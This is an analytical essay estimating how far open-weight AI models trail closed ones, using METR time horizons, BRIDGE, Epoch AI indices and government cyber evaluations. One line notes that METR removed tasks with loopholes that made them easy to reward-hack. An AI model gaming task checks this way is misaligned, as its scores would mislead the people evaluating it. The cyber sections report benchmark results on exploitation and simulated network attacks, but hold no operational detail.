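If *q* is 0.5 on every task, the gain is 25 percentage points, so two attempts raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. If the model instead always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has even odds on the rest, roughly as METR found for GPT-5, its average success rate on one attempt is still 50%. But *q* × (1 − *q*) is zero for the first two groups, so the gain is a third of 25 points, and two attempts raise the success rate to only 58%.

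| Attempts | Even odds on every task | A third always, a third never, a third at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

Other AIs show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of repeated runs by 26 AIs, where each set covered one AI on one task. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that a METR-style curve predicts, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Mixed results, the only ones that another attempt could improve, therefore made up 17% of the sets instead of the predicted 40% or so.

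If R1-0528's results cluster as much as GPT-5's, a second attempt would raise its success rate by a third as much as it would if attempts were independent. On 92-minute tasks, the rate would go from 33% to 40%, still well below o3's 50%. R1-0528's time horizon with two attempts would be about 51 minutes, compared with two hours if attempts were independent. The first closed model to reach 51 minutes was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the lag would be 3.1 months instead of 5.7.

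That is a useful gain for a cheap model, but a user of o3 can also try twice, which would raise o3's horizon to about 132 minutes and narrow the gap between the models from 1.56 doublings to 1.36. Repeated attempts can make an open-weight model the better buy for work that is easy to check. But comparing two attempts by R1-0528 with one by o3 mostly compares budgets, while the lag in months is meant to compare abilities.

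### A more flexible curve

The confidence intervals take METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time for granted. Nguyen and Fithian tested that relationship in October 2026, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They compared three models:

- The baseline was METR's logistic curve with one slope for all AIs.
- The second model replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve that can be steep in one place and flat in another. It could bend as the data required, but longer tasks could never become easier.
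- The third added *item-response theory*, the statistics of exams. It gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allowed for similarities within a family of tasks and between repeated runs.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four groups, and predicting the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models did better than the baseline on all 12 measures.

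Most of the improvement in prediction came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The baseline fits a straight line even though difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed on a task of any given length. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the flat region comes from the pooled results.

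Nguyen and Fithian don't report on any open-weight model, but five of the six that METR tested in June 2025 are in the flat region. Using a spline could change their horizons a lot, even if their abilities were exactly what METR's results imply.

Threshold lags are the most at risk of being distorted. On TH1, the lag is 18.2 months at a threshold of 5 minutes, 6.2 at 10 minutes and 4.3 at 20. If tasks of all three lengths are about equally hard, a model that can do one kind will soon be able to do the others, so the three lags should be much closer together. The differences between them would then come more from METR's straight line than from the progress of open-weight models. Trend-based lags are at risk only if someone replaces METR's published horizons with the new ones and counts doublings in minutes.

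Date-matched lags are the most reliable, because changing the shape of the curve doesn't change the order of the models. Using a common slope could reverse the order only of models that are nearly tied, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Forecasts of when open-weight models will catch up also depend on which growth curve is assumed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data with a similar item-response model, and all four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts differed widely, but their estimates of the past were similar, and a backward-looking lag depends only on those estimates.

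### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap also treats the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption in a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026. It accounted for the uncertainty from tasks with few human attempts, from failed attempts, and from tasks that no person completed, whose times METR had to estimate. It then carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

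The random part of the error widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. This would not change the range of date-matched lags for R1-0528, because the ends of the wider interval would still correspond to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to o3.

A systematic error could change the horizons much more. If METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual contractors differ from one another, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction. R1-0528's 31-minute horizon could really be 14 minutes or 72. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

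An error of this kind has almost no effect on two of the three lags. It multiplies every horizon by the same number, so date-matched lags don't change, and a trend-based lag changes only if the doubling time does. For R1-0528, a 10% change in the doubling time would change the lag by about half a month, much less than choosing a different period for the trend would.

Threshold lags do change if METR's horizons are all wrong by the same factor, because the threshold is a fixed number of minutes. The lag at the 20-minute threshold is 4.3 months on METR's scale. If the true horizons are all 2.3 times as long as METR's, models really pass 20 minutes when METR's scale puts them at 8.7. GPT-4o was the first closed model to do so, and DeepSeek-V3 was the first open-weight one, 7.5 months later. If the true horizons are shorter by the same factor, the threshold is at 46 minutes on METR's scale. gpt-oss-120b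 misses that by a minute, so the lag is the 8.4 months between the first closed model to pass, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the first open-weight one, Kimi K2 Thinking. Uncertainty about how long tasks take could therefore, on its own, make the lag at 20 minutes almost twice what the table of thresholds gives.

Some errors in human time affect some models more than others. Counting failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. If R1-0528 were at one end of that range and o3 at the other, the gap between them would change by 0.2 doublings, or about three weeks at 109 days per doubling. A change of that size could also reverse the order of two closely ranked models and move a date-matched lag by one step.

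An earlier check supports the finding about doubling times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reproduced METR's trend and then removed every task whose length METR had only estimated. The trend hardly changed. One explanation it offers is that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no AI completed them, so it made little difference whether METR had rated them at ten hours or twenty. If so, errors in those estimates should matter little for lags on TH1, where even the best open-weight model has a horizon under an hour. They could matter more for the newest closed models, which do complete such tasks. In METR's own simulations, noise in task lengths likewise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

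METR may have biased its estimates by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. Those contractors would have finished faster than average, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are. This would understate the best models' horizons more than weaker models', so the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. A trend-based lag would be affected less than the doubling time, because the number of doublings between an open-weight model and the closed leader would also be too low. If the bias grew steadily with each doubling of task length, the two errors would cancel exactly.

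## Changing task suites, upper limits and models never tested

METR measured all eight open-weight models on TH1, which it replaced with TH1.1 in January 2026. The newest closed models have scores only on TH1.1, so comparing them with the open-weight models requires combining results from different tests.

### What METR changed in January 2026

METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 others, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also revised 53 tasks by rewriting their definitions, correcting their human times, or both. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring programs, or loopholes that made them easy to reward-hack.

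The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the results for strong models more precise. For example, the top of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the original 14.

METR also stopped using Vivaria, software it had built in 2023 to run its tests, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran several models in both to see how much the move changed the results. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

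| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

Moving from Vivaria to Inspect cut o3's horizon by 17% with the old tasks but barely changed it with the new ones. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria on the old tasks, and concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to their scaffold. It attributes most of the change in its published horizons to the new tasks and to chance.

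Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% in Inspect, which could easily be chance. But at TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, a rise of that size equals 1.8 months of progress, so rerunning the same model on the same tasks can change a trend-based lag by that much.

METR retested only 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR also left out models that were far from the frontier at release, because they were unlikely to affect the trend. Leaving them out is reasonable for a chart of the frontier, but a lag calculation needs scores for the models behind it.

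### Old scores beside new ones

GPT-5's horizon is 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1, a difference of 0.63 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, switching GPT-5's score from TH1 to TH1.1 adds 2.7 months to its measured lead over any open-weight model scored on TH1.

Kimi K2 Thinking, the open-weight model with the longest horizon on TH1, shows the effect:

| Calculation | Kimi's horizon in minutes | GPT-5's horizon in minutes | Doubling time in days | Trend-based lag in months |
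|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from TH1 | 58 | 138 | 165 | 6.8 |
| TH1 horizons, TH1.1 doubling time | 58 | 138 | 131 | 5.4 |
| Kimi from TH1, the rest from TH1.1 | 58 | 214 | 131 | 8.1 |
| Everything from TH1.1, with an assumed score for Kimi | 62 | 214 | 131 | 7.7 |

The last row assumes that Kimi would gain 7% on the new suite, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did from a similar starting point. The two calculations that each use a single suite differ by less than a month. TH1.1 puts more doublings between Kimi and GPT-5, but each doubling takes less time, so the two changes partly cancel out. Mixing the suites removes this offset, and the estimate can be anywhere from 5.4 to 8.1 months.

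The DeepSeek models' results on TH1.1 are harder to guess. Their TH1 horizons of 18 to 31 minutes are between those of GPT-4o, whose horizon fell by almost half on TH1.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon did not fall. The DeepSeek models' horizons would probably fall, but nobody can say by how much without testing them.

Date matching has the same problem. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon on TH1.1 with Kimi's 58-minute horizon from the older suite matches Kimi to Claude instead of o3, which gives a lag of 8.4 months instead of 6.7.

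METR could solve this by rerunning the open-weight models. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking are still online, so anyone can run them on a new suite. METR can't do the same with a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

### The 16-hour limit

TH1.1 soon became too easy for the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, called it "nearly saturated". On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

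The limit comes from how METR fits its curve. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the suite has many shorter tasks that it mostly completes and many longer ones that it mostly fails, so METR can estimate fairly well the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate falls to 50% at some length beyond them. The estimate then depends on a handful of failures and on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape at lengths where METR has no tasks.

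*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening even below the limit. METR, where Cotra works, estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, which left few tasks that could show where it stops succeeding. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at TH1.1's 89 days per doubling for models since 2024.

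When the closed leader's horizon is 12 hours and the open-weight model's is one hour, the two estimates depend mostly on different tasks, so few of their errors cancel out. This makes a trend-based estimate of the lag very imprecise, and almost meaningless once the leader's horizon exceeds 16 hours.

A date-matched lag can still be measured despite the task suite's upper limit, because it doesn't depend on how far ahead the current leader is. For example, a new open-weight model with a TH1.1 horizon of 110 minutes would be matched to o3, at 121 minutes, whether Mythos Preview's true horizon was 17 hours or 70. TH1.1 is therefore still good enough to date-match any open-weight model whose horizon is well below 16 hours, even though METR has had to look for harder tasks to test the newest closed models.

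### TH2 and the November 2026 update

METR's next version, TH2, is part of the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. The update covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. Its title describes these abilities as improving rapidly but "getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as work that calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, on the longer tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish jobs that take a person about a working week. That is well above TH1.1's limit.

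The models did much worse on the judgment tasks. In one, described by Newsroom America, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A task that every model fails can't yet help measure a lag because, like a task that every model solves, it doesn't rank the models. Even a lag measured precisely on software work with checkable results might not apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

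TH2 will produce a date-matched lag only if METR also runs older closed models on it, because an open-weight model's match is usually a closed model released several months earlier. If METR tests only the current leaders, an open-weight model may score below all of them, which would show only that its match is older than any model tested. Testing older models is more urgent because closed models are being withdrawn, and each one withdrawn without a TH2 score leaves a permanent gap.

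### The models METR has not tested

No DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, K3 or K3.1, GLM-5 or Qwen 3 model has a time horizon on TH1 or TH1.1. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, is the last open-weight model in METR's log. Between releasing TH1.1 and May 8, 2026, METR added eight models to its chart, all of them closed. Nguyen and Fithian noted in October that the chart had no later additions. The result reported from the November update is for GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether METR has run any open-weight model on TH2.

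METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its capacity is limited, and it prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes a result once the model is public and it has an estimate it trusts, so a missing score doesn't mean that a model did badly. Open-weight models also take extra work because METR has to find a suitable host.

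These gaps can make the lag look far too long. By METR's scores alone, no open-weight model had reached a one-hour horizon by December 5, 2026, more than 19 months after o3 did. It is much more likely that several have passed it but METR has not tested them.

Missing closed models have the opposite effect. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a horizon. If one of these was the first closed model to reach the level of some later open-weight model, date matching will use a closed model released afterwards, which makes the lag too short. Researchers who use METR's chart have to allow for both errors and have no reason to expect them to cancel.

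### Predicting a horizon from Epoch AI's index

Many more models have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's index of general capability, than have time horizons. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, using the same kind of statistics as exam designers. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, note that its scores correlate with METR's horizons across models. That suggests an easy way to fill the gaps. One takes the models that have both measurements and fits a line:

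> log₂ h = a + b × ECI score

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *a* and *b* are the best-fitting constants. Putting DeepSeek V4's ECI score into the equation would give its predicted horizon.

The correlation is weaker support for this prediction than it seems. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two measures of ability will rise together over several years. The prediction depends on whether open-weight and closed models with the same index score also have the same horizon, and METR has tested too few recent open-weight models to tell.

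The mix of subjects matters too. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports separate ECI scores for different subjects:

| Model | Overall ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

An equation based on the overall index would give GPT-6 Astra a longer time horizon than Fable 5.1, mainly because of its high mathematics score of 170. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, where Fable 5.1 is ahead. Using the software index would help, but it would still not measure how well a model handles long tasks in particular.

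Even a perfect fit would not make the predicted horizons independent evidence about the lag. They rank the models exactly as the index does, so if one predicts the horizons of both the open-weight and the closed models, the date-matched lag will equal the ECI lag to the day. If the index includes question-answering benchmarks, that overlap alone will tend to make this lag agree with the lag measured on such benchmarks.

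Predicting only the open-weight horizons and comparing them with measured closed ones gives a different estimate of the lag, but it hides the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose open-weight models are worse at long tasks, and their horizons are half as long as those of closed models with the same ECI score. An equation fitted mostly to closed models would predict open-weight horizons twice as long as the real ones. If horizons double every 110 days, the estimated lag would be 3.6 months too short. Researchers could find this error by running a few open-weight models on METR's tasks, but not by adding more benchmark results to the index.

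### BRIDGE

Liu and colleagues start from individual tasks instead of a finished index. Their method, BRIDGE, estimates how hard each task is from which models succeed at it, then converts that difficulty into human time. It works in three steps.

1. Collect the successes and failures of many models on many tasks, and fit this equation to all of them together:

> success probability = sigmoid(a × (θ − b))

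Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

2. Use METR's 170 original tasks, which have human times, to fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line explains 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81), and one extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

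3. Apply the line to tasks nobody has timed. A model's 50% horizon is the human time that corresponds to a difficulty equal to its ability.

Liu and colleagues applied BRIDGE to four other sets of tasks: software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, machine learning competitions from MLE-bench, office and professional work from GDPval, and security challenges from Cybench. Cybench includes the time taken by the first human team to solve each challenge, and 92.3% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and double those times. When the researchers asked two language models to estimate the times directly, the estimates were consistently too high. BRIDGE also works well when results are missing, since deleting 70% of the data hardly changed the ranking of the models' abilities (a correlation of 0.98).

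That makes BRIDGE attractive for open-weight models. Someone could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on public tasks, estimate its ability and convert that to a horizon without METR's private tasks or a host that METR trusts. One unit of ability corresponds to 1.18 doublings of the horizon, or about seven months at BRIDGE's doubling time of roughly six months.

BRIDGE's horizons are not interchangeable with METR's, though. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first among the models it covers and puts the best horizon at roughly two hours. METR's TH1.1 figure for Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, which is 1.4 doublings longer. Comparing a BRIDGE horizon for an open-weight model with METR horizons for closed ones could add six months to the estimated lag from that difference alone. Part of the difference may come from the fitted line, because this kind of regression pulls estimates for the hardest tasks towards the average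 length.

BRIDGE also takes its human times from METR, along with any errors in them, and includes METR's test results in its data. Its doubling time of about six months is therefore not fully independent confirmation of METR's. BRIDGE shares the straight-line assumption that Nguyen and Fithian found too simple.

As with the ECI, converting scores into minutes adds no information to a date-matched lag, which is the lag in ability across the tasks in BRIDGE. Those tasks mostly require an agent to act in a computer environment, so the lag could still be useful evidence about agents, and better evidence than a horizon predicted from a general index. But it would apply only to SWE-bench, MLE-bench and BRIDGE's other benchmarks, and could not show how DeepSeek V4 would do on METR's suite. The two methods can also rank different closed models first, which can change which one an open-weight model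 matches. Epoch AI's index, for example, put Gemini 3 Pro first when BRIDGE put Opus 4.5 ahead.

### Naam's criticism

The day after METR's November update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are far too long. He compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their AI handles real work inside the companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

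The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

There is reason to doubt the 26.7-hour figure even without the companies' data. A model with an 80% horizon that long must have an even longer 50% horizon, far above the 16 hours above which METR considers TH1.1 unreliable, so nobody could have checked the extrapolation against reliable TH1.1 measurements in that range.

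But Naam's ratios combine the error in the extrapolation with the difference between two kinds of work, because they compare a predicted score on tidy, automatically checked tasks with results on messy work inside a company. If the companies measured their tasks by how long their own experienced researchers would need, a gap like the 5- to 18-fold one between METR's contractors and its maintainers could account for much of a ratio of 33, leaving a factor of about two to seven.

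Naam's addendum responds to three objections from critics: that the ECI may not be the best measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The objection about Anthropic matters mainly for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the whole frontier with those two companies, because the other ratios, 33 and 41, compare each company's models only with that company's own models.

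Impossible tasks could matter more, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If 15% of the internal tasks can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of the tasks at every length can't be done, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

Naam's finding about growth matters more than his ratios for the lag between open-weight and closed models. Making every horizon 33 times shorter would change neither date-matched nor trend-based lags. But if horizons double more slowly on real work than on METR's chart, each doubling between an open-weight model and the closed frontier represents more months, and the trend-based lag for real work would be longer. The number of doublings might also be different on real work, and data on OpenAI's and Google's models can't show whether open-weight models lose more ability there than closed ones do.

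## Task-length tests in cybersecurity and without written reasoning

No open-weight model released in 2026 has a score on TH1 or TH1.1, but government institutes and research groups have tested several of them on cybersecurity tasks. In most of their results, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, though only some of these tests measure task length.

### The UK institute's two tests

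The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

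Neither range comes from time horizons. AISI measured the success rate on short tasks and the progress through a simulated network:

- The *narrow tasks* are 70 self-contained security problems. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and averaged the success rates. The easiest 18 tasks suit technical people with little security knowledge, and the hardest 8 suit experts with at least ten years' experience.
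- A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the agent has to complete a long chain of steps. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed.

Both tests rank the models, which is all that a date-matched lag needs.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it was compared with | Lag in months |
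|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |

The last row doesn't fit AISI's summary of four to seven months well. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Since V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, the first closed model to match V4-Pro may be older still. V4-Pro's lag on the range therefore falls within the six to ten months that AISI found in 2025, and the evidence that the gap has shrunk comes mostly from the narrow tasks.

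V4-Pro's five-month lag on the narrow tasks could also be too short an estimate. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reads AISI's chart as putting the model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If its score is close enough to GPT-5's to count as equal, the lag grows by about three months.

GLM-5.2's result on the narrow tasks is better supported. The model matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, so the token limit doesn't explain the lag. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their full abilities.

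The lag was longer on the range for both models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going, and AISI says it can't tell which from its data. Only the second would be a weakness at long tasks as such. AISI also has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the comparison as weaker evidence.

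In 2025, open-weight models seem to have been further behind in cybersecurity than on METR's tasks. METR's scores for models released from January to September of that year give date-matched lags of 3.0 to 5.7 months, all below the bottom of AISI's range. But METR and AISI may not have tested the same models, so the subject of the tasks may not fully explain the difference.

AISI compared the models at equal numbers of tokens rather than at equal cost. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The open-weight models' lag could be shorter at equal cost, but only if they succeed more often when given more attempts or tokens.

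### Two more government assessments

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI relied mainly on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and on a set of 285 security puzzles. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes in the setup. These steps make the kind of hosting fault that could have affected METR's Kimi result much less likely here.

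The four-month lag doesn't hold even for ordinary software work. On a private CAISI test in which agents rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. Across all the subjects it tested, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, for an overall lag of six months.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated network The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole range in one of its ten runs.

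Kimi K3's one successful run gives a surprisingly short threshold lag. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April, but Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. GPT-5.5, from the same month, was public and completed the range in three of ten runs. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, so open-weight models trailed the first public closed model to complete the range by only about three months. But a model that completes the range 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, so Kimi K3 could have missed the threshold by chance.

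The leading closed models have since moved on to a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The open-weight lag on this range can't be measured until someone reports an open-weight model that can solve it.

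### Time horizons in cybersecurity

AISI calculates time horizons from its narrow tasks, but only for the most capable models of each period, which have all been closed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the time for the rest. AISI then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

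In February 2026, AISI estimated that these horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, Clark's figure of a 4.3-month lag for GLM-5.2 equals 0.9 doublings, which would put the open-weight model's horizon at a little over half the closed leader's. The real gap in June was probably larger, because GPT-5.5 had risen well above the trend. AISI can't say exactly how far above, since its longest task takes 12 hours and GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take eight hours or more.

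Lyptus Research calculated a horizon-based lag for an open-weight model from 2026. Its study used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human completion times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best closed models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours and that open models trailed by 5.7 months. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* identifies the open model as GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2.

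By coincidence, Lyptus also found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024. If the leading model had a three-hour horizon, a model exactly one doubling behind it would have a horizon of about an hour and a half.

Raising the token limit lengthened one model's horizon by more than the lag between open and closed models. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, its horizon went from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. With the larger budget, the lag would stay the same if GLM-5 gained as much from the extra tokens, but would be much longer if it tended to stall as GLM-5.2 did on AISI's range.

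Cyber horizons from different groups can't be combined, just as scores from TH1 and TH1.1 can't. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls applying METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in June 2025 and finding that the best models had a horizon of six minutes, with horizons doubling about every five months. At that rate, going from six minutes to three hours would take five doublings, or about two years, but Lyptus's three-hour models came out less than a year later. Most of the difference must come from the tests, and Peters notes that the 2025 evaluations gave models only one attempt.

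### Epoch AI's cyber index

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on October 16, 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Its score matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The index applies the method of Epoch AI's general index to cybersecurity alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the June version. Epoch AI collected scores on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The scores came from public leaderboards, developers' reports and published charts, and Epoch AI combined them into one ability score per model. Where a benchmark contains impossible tasks, Epoch AI lowered the maximum score. For example, it treats 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym because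 the benchmark's creators think that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way.

A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark to have a place in the index. Several of the benchmarks are internal tests that closed developers run on their own models, so an open-weight model's place depends more on public benchmarks, whose tasks its developer could have trained on.

The index overlaps with AISI's analysis. The June version includes AISI's narrow tasks, with each of the four difficulty levels as a separate benchmark, and AISI's cyber ranges. It also shares ExploitBench and two older benchmarks with CAISI, and Lyptus supplied the results for two other benchmarks. When these groups report similar lags, some of the agreement comes from using the same tests. The index doesn't measure task length, because it mixes success rates on short puzzles with progress through long simulated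 attacks.

GLM-5.3's lag is hard to reconcile with GLM-5.2's without knowing the date from which it is counted. Counting back six to seven months from August 14, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gives January or February, about when Opus 4.6 came out. That would mean Epoch AI's index rates Z.ai's models lower than AISI and CAISI do, because both institutes had already placed the weaker GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Counting back from mid-October instead gives March or April, which fits well with the institutes' results.

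The figures in months are also less precise than they look. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. GLM-5.3's position is probably uncertain by a few months too.

Single benchmarks give even less consistent answers. These are Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*:

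| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six-hour runs | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5 by a wide margin on the two benchmarks that still separate the leading models. It does not trail on CyberGym, but Epoch AI considers that benchmark essentially saturated.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They meant that both models have the same kind of ability, not that they score equally. The security firm Irregular found a more limited ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage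 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

### Whether developers hold cyber ability back

It isn't clear whether open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity than they do overall. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and four months on its general index, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, with four months in cybersecurity and six overall. One suggested explanation for a longer cyber lag is that some open-weight developers deliberately limit their models' cyber capabilities.

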